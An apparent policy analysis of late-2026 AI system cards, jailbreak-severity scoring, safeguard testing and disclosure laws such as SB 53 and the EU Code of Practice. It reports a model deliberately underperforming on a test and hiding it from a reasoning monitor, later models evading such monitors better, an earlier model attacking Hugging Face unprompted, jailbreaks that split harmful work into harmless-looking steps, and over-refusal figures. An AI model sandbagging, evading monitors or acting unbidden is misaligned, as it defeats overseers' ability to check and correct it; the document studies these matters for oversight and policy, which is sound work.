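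*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the government score jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its universality, depth, "unlocks" and diffusion. Unlocks roughly correspond to capability gain in Anthropic's draft, and diffusion to discoverability. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in the draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. This was the main distinction in the UK institute's results on Fable 5.

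A government assessor would have less reason to score jailbreaks low, but the events of June suggest it might score them high for political reasons or keep the evidence secret. Whoever does the scoring, outsiders should be able to see the four scores and the models used for comparison. If the details of a jailbreak are too sensitive to publish, a second institute could repeat the comparison privately.

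### Use of the scale in the Fable 5.1 system card

The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the same four axes. Anthropic writes in the card that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. The card does not give a CJS level for any jailbreak.

This claim is weaker than Anthropic's statement at Fable 5's launch that testers had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that provides high uplift. A universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might therefore not count as critical. The newer claim is also compatible with any number of jailbreaks at CJS-3.

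The card includes findings that Anthropic could have scored. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. In one, the model only found and fixed a vulnerability, which Anthropic now allows. In the other ten, the model helped with parts of a task that each looked harmless on their own. Four of those led to a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied critical steps.

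Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results by themselves, but it gives no test results to support this. If they could, all four would be CJS-0. The comparison would be worth running because the capability gain determines whether the other three scores count.

Anthropic has also changed what its classifiers block. Like Opus 5, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which Amazon's researchers needed a workaround to get Fable 5 to do. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5, because it chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

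## GPT-6 Astra released, Anthropic's next model held back

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it believed could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that his company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. OpenAI defended its decision in a long system card, while Amodei mentioned the pause as an example in an essay about AI policy.

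### The Critical level

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

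Because the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of Astra, monitored all its tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI paused any work that didn't comply until it did. For the release, OpenAI applied its usual requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

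The best evidence that Astra had reached the threshold came from tests in which experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

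Other results were less clear. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspects the model remembered some of them. On 20 newer flaws, its success rate was at most 31.5%.

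"Many hardened critical systems" therefore overstates what Astra had broken. OpenAI was right to be cautious, and it published Irregular's result even though that result suggested less need for caution.

### The safeguards

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it, or the model could attack something without being asked, as an earlier OpenAI model had done to Hugging Face.

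OpenAI has several safeguards against malicious users. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity can pause an answer while another system checks it. A separate monitor scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which can block the answer. Accounts that seem risky get a model with stricter refusal training, and OpenAI can ban them. Users who want help with advanced security work have to apply for Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders.

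These safeguards block a lot of legitimate work. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. The 2.4% is a typical-case result, so it doesn't measure how well the safeguards resist attack. The gap makes a defender's account worth stealing, and OpenAI requires individual members of the programme to turn on stronger account security.

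### What the remaining 8.5% means

Astra refused 91.5% of the attacks in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak set (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement. Their width suggests that the set contained roughly 350 prompts, of which Astra failed to refuse about 30. Cyber was Astra's weakest category. It scored between 94.7% and 98.3% in the other four, which covered biology and violence.

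The comparison probably exaggerates how much harder Astra is to jailbreak. The prompts came from AI attackers trying to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that could adapt over several messages, which is better evidence of progress.

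OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and monitors that customers' requests pass through, so the 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would work on the product. OpenAI didn't mention this when it announced the two percentages on 1 September, and a reader could easily have concluded that about one jailbreak attempt in 12 succeeds. That would understate the product's safety, since the product is presumably harder to break than the model alone.

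The rate for the whole product is:

P(attack works) = P(model complies) × P(other safeguards miss it, given that the model complied)

Only the first factor is known for this set because, as with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested its monitor on different material. If the other safeguards caught 90% of the attacks that got past the model, the combined rate would be 0.85%, or about three of the 350 prompts. If the prompts that get past the model usually get past the monitor too, the rate could be close to 8.5%. OpenAI could measure the combined rate by running the roughly 30 successful prompts through the finished product, and could publish how many still worked.

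Even the combined rate would matter less than whether an attack that gets past the safeguards can be reused. Suppose a cyberattack requires 50 harmful answers, and each attempt independently has a 0.85% chance of getting one. The attacker would need about 5,900 attempts on average and would probably lose the account long before finishing. With one universal jailbreak that gets past every layer, the attacker would need about 50 attempts.

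### Old jailbreaks and new ones

OpenAI's retests come closer to answering that question because they covered the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI found that neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. This is a strong result because Astra can complete that benchmark when its safeguards allow it to.

The search for new techniques went less well, because OpenAI found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added mitigations and wrote that it was still testing them against new and adapted attacks. It did not say how many jailbreaks it found or how far the help went. OpenAI is not publicly known to have left any vulnerability unfixed, but it has not reported that the mitigations passed a retest.

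OpenAI's testers had inside access that real attackers lack, including access to the model's reasoning. The timing of OpenAI's announcement is harder to defend, because the 1 September post said both that OpenAI believed the safeguards were sufficient for release and that a new wave of red teaming was under way.

Four private companies also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block, and OpenAI then rated its severity partly by how capable the model remained. These criteria are sensible for finding the most dangerous jailbreaks, but the companies may have found less severe ones that didn't meet them. OpenAI didn't report how many hours the companies spent.

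The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing on GPT-5.6. The red-teaming section of Astra's card describes no attack by the institute on the model's safeguards. The institute instead tested how easily Astra's reasoning could be monitored. The absence of a universal jailbreak from outside testers is therefore much less reassuring than it would be if the institute had tried to find one and failed.

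Astra scored lower on an outside biology test than on OpenAI's own. SecureBio, the non-profit that worked on xAI's benchmark, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed 95.3% of SecureBio's harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. On OpenAI's test of severe biology requests, the model alone answered safely 99.8% of the time. The two tests used different requests and different standards for what a model should refuse.

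### Monitoring a model that can hide its reasoning

OpenAI added a monitor to stop Astra from causing harm on its own initiative. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions while it works and can pause or end a task. OpenAI warns that it may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after harm has happened. The monitor also doesn't cover one older developer interface, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time.

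Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this without being told to.

This finding affects the release decision because capability tests assume that a model is doing its best. It is less alarming because Astra was following instructions, and because monitors that also see a model's actions catch sabotage much more reliably. Without such instructions, Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But the finding still weakens one of the layers that the case for release depends on. Forkast reported that two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, had publicly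 said they were deeply concerned about the decline.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary for the public, lists the decline among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI deserves credit for saying publicly that its new model is harder to supervise than the old one, since few companies disclose this about a new product. In the full card, OpenAI also promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned.

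### GPT-6.2 and the adjusted refusals

Some of Astra's progress did not carry over to the next version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance, adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, and released the models.

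Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praises OpenAI for reporting this plainly and writes that the change "partly mitigated" the problem. His restatement doesn't include the size of the change, so it can't be compared with the 91.5% for the first Astra.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test using requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests, unlike the first Astra. SecureBio told OpenAI, and the updated version refused all of them. Versions with all the production safeguards refused them throughout.

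The early version would therefore have been safe on this benchmark only because of the classifiers. If a single jailbreak had got past them, the model itself would have offered almost no resistance. SecureBio had access from 26 October, sent its first findings on 30 October, received the updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. An outside tester had checked the fix before release, which OpenAI had not managed with ChatGPT agent in 2025.

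A model that refuses a wider range of requests will score better on a jailbreak test, even if jailbreaks work as well as before on the requests it still answers. The extra refusals also affect legitimate users. With the first Astra, refusals of harmless biology requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, while safe answers to severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%. That looks like a good trade, but readers need both numbers to judge it.

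Mowshowitz also reports that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than the first Astra did. OpenAI may have stayed within its limit on how far monitoring can decline, but nobody can check this against the September card.

### Anthropic's three delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are willing to hold a model back. As an example of the sacrifices Anthropic had made, he writes that it had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

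Press reports mixed this up with another delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the release would wait six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attached the six weeks to pretraining, the first stage of building a model. The second account is more likely to be right, because the sentence about the release gives no length of time. Anthropic appears to have described three separate delays:

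| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Condition for ending the delay |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Better classifiers, with no date |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| Pretraining of the next model, by at least six weeks | Security of the model's weights, and alignment | Satisfactory progress, probably by January |

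Amodei said Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Johnson applies this January condition to the release, but it fits the pretraining delay better, since Lotz also reports that Anthropic would extend that delay if necessary. According to Lotz, no security incident prompted the delay.

Amodei did not give an attack success rate, number of hours or group of testers when he explained the release pause. Anthropic had been more specific in June, when it said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of attack by top experts. It may now want stronger protection for a more capable model, or the new classifiers may have failed to meet even the June standard. They could also have blocked too many harmless requests, although Amodei's wording suggests the problem was weak protection.

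The pause does not imply that Anthropic's existing products are unsafe, because classifiers that are good enough for Fable 5.1 may be inadequate for a model that can do more damage. The standard should rise with capability. But if Anthropic intends to use the same classifiers for both models, customers would benefit from knowing what its testers found.

### How far outsiders can check

Outsiders can test OpenAI's decision because anyone with an account can attack Astra. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak can compare it with what OpenAI wrote in the card. Only Anthropic and its chosen evaluators can attack its unreleased model, so if Anthropic held it back for some other reason, such as a shortage of computing power, the public couldn't tell.

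OpenAI's advantage is smaller than the length of its card suggests. Its published safeguards section summarizes an internal report and leaves out details useful to attackers. Readers can check many of the individual results but can't reproduce the reasoning from those results to the "sufficiently minimize" conclusion. The card doesn't show whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if the four companies had found one serious jailbreak, or if Astra had refused 85% of the cyber attacks instead of 91.5%.

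Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's own reports have a similar limit, since "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Ball argues that a report can run to hundreds of pages and still be incomplete.

Johnson reports that Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access". They could confirm that the classifiers had fallen short without revealing how anyone broke them. Anthropic could also publish a condition for release in advance. In an invented example, it might say, "Our testers found a universal jailbreak in 12 hours. We will release the model when outside experts have spent 120 hours on the final safeguards without finding one." At 95% confidence, that result would mean such experts find fewer than one every 40 hours.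 Publishing the condition would also make it embarrassing for Anthropic to release the model early because a competitor had released its own first.

A company can also choose an option between full release and a pause. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, at the US government's request, and it initially limited Astra's advanced cyber access to a small group of testers. A preview lets some outsiders look for weaknesses while few people can exploit them, though the company still decides who gets access.

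### The arguments for releasing and for waiting

OpenAI's main argument for release is that defenders need to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and that Astra helps them do it. This argument supports the Daybreak programme better than it supports general release, because the default version blocks most of the work that defenders want. Ordinary users still benefit from Astra's other abilities, and OpenAI would say that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

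After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until late August. So both companies slowed down when they thought their safeguards were inadequate. They differed in what they published and in whether the safeguards were ready when they announced their decisions.

Amodei presents Anthropic's restraint as part of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's careful practices pressure others through recruitment, customers and the press. He says the strategy works best for a company in the lead, which is also a reason to keep building quickly. He wrote that the six-week training delay was "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei had also defended Anthropic's record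 in October by pointing out that it held Mythos back for four months.

Critics can reply that Anthropic is only slowing the part of its work that the public sees. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that the company was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This could be true even during a pause in releases, because a company can keep training models and using them internally. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a frontier model for research on future models, which addresses this concern directly, but two weeks is short and Amodei calls the measure experimental.

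The pause was also voluntary. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company had stopped promising to halt training at set danger thresholds. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. That may be true, but without that promise, Anthropic can end this pause whenever it decides its classifiers are good enough, by a standard it hasn't published.

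I think OpenAI's decision to release Astra was defensible, given the retests and the restricted access, but OpenAI should have waited until its fixes for the newly found jailbreaks passed a retest. Anthropic's pause is harder to judge. It was right if the classifiers were as weak as Amodei implied, and a minor mistake if they weren't. But the announcement is poor evidence that Anthropic applies a stricter standard than OpenAI, because Anthropic didn't state its standard.

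## What system cards disclose and what standards and laws require

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have rules for developers of the most capable AI models. These rules mostly require developers to write down how they manage severe risks, follow what they wrote and describe the results. None of them sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that safeguards must hold, so the public still depends largely on a company's system card for information about a particular jailbreak test.

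### What two detailed cards contain

The table compares the September 2026 cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Both companies have since released newer versions.

| Detail | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' effort | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests by Trajectory Labs; over 6,700 prompts by 10a Labs | 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated search; no hours for the four outside companies |
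| Safeguards on or off | Off for hacking ability, on for cyber jailbreaks | Off for the main jailbreak score, on for retests of earlier jailbreaks |
| Possible bypasses | 11 described, all using requests that Anthropic says its policy allows | New jailbreaks found, but no number given; fixes still in testing |
| False refusals | 0% through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai, without the classifiers | Rose from 1.1% to 2.2% for harmless biology requests |
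| Rule for release | Hacking ability is in the lower of two tiers; no pass mark for safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm; no pass mark |

Some other developers have disclosed less. Google published no absolute attack success rates for prompt injections against Gemini 3, and xAI's card for Grok 4.20 reported no result for the numerical limit that xAI had set itself.

Even a detailed system card is the developer's own summary. Anthropic quotes only half a sentence from 10a Labs, that "refusal behavior was consistently restrictive in cyber tasks", so readers can't tell what else the firm wrote. A tester's own report is more useful. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), about attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The institute states in the abstract that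 the cyber safeguards were off, so readers know that the results don't show what the models would do in public use.

The 0% in the table shows why such notes matter. Anthropic measured it without the product's classifiers, so it leaves out the harmless requests that those classifiers block, as does the figure for Fable 5.

Anthropic also concludes in the card that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks compared with Claude Opus 4.8. It reasons that the classifiers consistently triggered in its capability tests and Opus 4.8 answered instead. But nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests. An attacker who did evade them would reach a model that, without safeguards, wrote working Firefox exploits in 98.0% of trials. The claim is sound for ordinary use, but whether it holds for determined attackers depends on the separate jailbreak tests.

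### Versions and changing scores

Anthropic tested the final version of Fable 5.1 unless it notes otherwise, but its outside evaluators tested "different iterations of the model". The version tested can change the result completely, as SecureBio found when it tested two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The right document can also be hard to find. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, a further addendum for Luna dated 29 October, and an addendum to the Astra card that covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Publishing updates is good practice, but a customer who reads only the original card may rely on results from before the model changed.

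The same model can score differently from one system card to the next. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 98.51% of harmful requests on Claude.ai. In September, it reported 99.54% for the same model and attributed such differences to routine updates of the test. Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%. It seems to give about two thirds fewer harmful responses than Fable 5 when compared with the June figure, but almost the same number when compared with the September figure. Readers should therefore compare models using figures from the same card where possible.

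Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated jailbreak test and added seven. It handled the change well by rerunning the older models under the new conditions, which gives some support to its statement that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5.

Anthropic's newer claim about Fable 5.2's safeguards needs the same kind of evidence. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Both could be true if the classifiers now make fewer mistakes on harmless requests. But the 55% figure comes from ordinary use, so it can't show that the new classifiers resist attackers as well as the old ones.

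System cards most often omit the rule that connects results to a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's second biology threshold, but complains that the company doesn't say what score would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Without a stated limit, readers can't tell whether 15 days is close to the threshold or far below it.

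### The STREAM standard

A common checklist would make such gaps easier to see. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Examples of what a card should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat a test relates to, what score would be worrying, and a sample question |
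| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, and checks on human or automated graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how testers got the best performance out of the model |
| Performance | Average or maximum scores, margins of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreements |

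Under STREAM, if details are too dangerous to publish, the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the card includes a statement from that body.

The first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It leaves out red teaming and studies of whether a model helps people, so a card could meet every criterion without mentioning jailbreaks. It also assesses only how well a developer reports a test, so a clear description of a poor test can still score highly.

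Most of the criteria would also suit jailbreak tests if they covered the attacker's skill, time, number of attempts and feedback. The Fable 5.1 card omits some of this information even for one of its best-described tests. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 questions with legitimate uses. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts the attacker made at each question or how often the judge was wrong. With no successes on 100 harmful questions, the success rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

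### How three cards scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three cards from spring 2025. They chose the cards for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no card for their best model, or too little information for a useful comparison.

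No card came close to a full score. For its best-documented test, the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the Gemini card met five of 19. The o3 card met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another. A card that combined the best practices from all three would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, eight of them fully. Each company could therefore have improved its card a lot by copying the others.

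None of the cards met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

These omissions can hide changes in risk. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, but it used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder format, in which the model must pick all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

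Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately before all three discussed it, and they invited the companies to object. But all three had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their cards before the standard existed. Three cards from one season are also too few to describe the industry in late 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed.

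### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models that could cause large-scale harm, for example through weapons or cyberattacks. xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

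Developers who sign must define risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which they consider a risk low enough to proceed. For the main risks, these criteria are measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must not release the model before dealing with that risk.

The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model's abilities after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that someone might get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

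In a hypothetical example of a margin for jailbreaks, a developer decides that experts should need at least 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and a single search takes them 60. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, that result is compatible with an average as low as 20 hours, at 95% confidence. A developer that took the margin seriously would therefore keep testing, even though the search lasted 20 hours longer than the threshold.

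The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. The requirement depends on how the developer releases the model, so an open-weight model needs protection that still works after people have downloaded and modified it. But "sufficiently" leaves the standard almost as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

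The Code requires more in a Model Report than most system cards disclose. The developer must tell the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and what foreseeable conditions would make that argument fail. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Regulators therefore receive sample questions and the conditions that would change the conclusion, both of which were missing from all three cards in the STREAM study. The public may see much less, because developers have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

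### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and decide on deployment. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

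When developers covered by the law release a new or substantially modified model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. The law doesn't require them to report attack success rates, testers' hours or unresolved jailbreaks, so a very brief card might comply.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Developers must report certain safety incidents to the state, but finding a universal jailbreak does not by itself count as one.

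SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also can't make such statements about whether they follow their own framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a sincere belief isn't enough if the company barely tested the model. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation.

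Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks inadvertently favors vague commitments. A company can break the law by missing a number it published, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only "acceptable" risk. When xAI dropped its 1-in-20 limit, it removed a standard that the attorney general could have enforced.

### When "no universal jailbreak found" could mislead

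Whether this sentence misleads depends on what the developer knows and what readers will assume. The table gives invented cases about a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

| Statement | What the developer knows | Likely to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model has no universal jailbreak" | Testers stopped after 100 hours without finding one | Yes |
| "Our bug bounty found no universal jailbreak" | Experts outside the bounty found one | Yes, unless the developer mentions it |
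| "Our bug bounty found no universal jailbreak" | Participants attacked an older model | Probably, if readers will assume they attacked the new one |
| "Experts spent 100 hours attacking the released version and found no universal jailbreak" | This is accurate, and nobody else has found one | No, even if someone finds one the next day |

The second case resembles one of Anthropic's classifier bounties, and the third resembles its launch post for Fable 5. In both, Anthropic could argue that it had published the missing fact elsewhere. Under SB 53, a court would also have to decide whether the omission was material. That is hard to judge when, as Anthropic points out, there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

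Publishing the correction elsewhere isn't always a defence in consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for misleading claims or omissions that matter to reasonable consumers, and it has long held that accurate fine print doesn't necessarily cure a misleading headline. EU law on unfair commercial practices similarly covers factually correct statements whose overall presentation deceives the average consumer. These rules also cover claims that SB 53 usually wouldn't, such as a promise that an agent ignores malicious instructions in email. Under the AI Act, a developer that gives regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information can face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

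Naming the evidence makes a claim easier to defend. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that, "based on retrospective testing", it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Readers can ask what OpenAI tested, and OpenAI can show that it had grounds for the belief. Vague praise is also fairly safe legally because it is hard to prove false, but it tells customers very little. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits "strong" safeguards with letting the company offer Fable to everyone.

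### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office said the state's attorney general could also sue over false statements.

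The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, allowing a court to examine the release decision. The final version relies on transparency instead.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is similar to California's law. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which large developers will need from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

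Neither law sets a numerical standard for robustness, so an auditor would have to work largely from the developer's own standard. With access to the test records, the auditor could still check facts that a system card leaves open, such as whether testers spent 1,000 hours, which model they attacked and whether the company left out a successful jailbreak. A promise that risk is "acceptable" would be much harder to audit.

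### How much to disclose

Publishing the number of testers, their hours, their access and their results gives attackers very little help, but the wording of a working jailbreak would help them a great deal. Disclosures between these two are harder to decide on. Reporting that cyber was Astra's weakest category helps customers judge the product, but it also shows attackers where to start. Reporting that experts broke the safeguards in 12 hours might encourage others to try for that long.

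For an unresolved jailbreak, a developer could publish that the jailbreak exists, what kind of harm it involves, how much effort it took and when the developer expects to fix it. Until that date, the developer could share the technique only with a government institute. SB 53 already permits redactions for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company could abuse this by calling an embarrassing result a security risk. STREAM's statement from an independent body is a good check on this, because that body can see what the company removed.

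Developers can also attract unfair coverage by disclosing unfavorable results. In the summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate among the models it tested as agents. Anthropic ran those tests without its production safeguards, and the model also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate. A headline about the refusal rate alone would be accurate but unfair, and a competitor that never published the comparison would avoid such a headline.

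Laws against misleading statements can further discourage disclosure if they penalize errors in long system cards but not omissions in short ones. The good-faith exception helps because a developer with careful records can show that its claim was reasonable at the time. Requiring every large developer to fill in the same basic fields, including the attacker, effort, version and known unfixed bypasses, would help more. A company could still write "not tested" or "withheld", but readers and auditors would see the gap.
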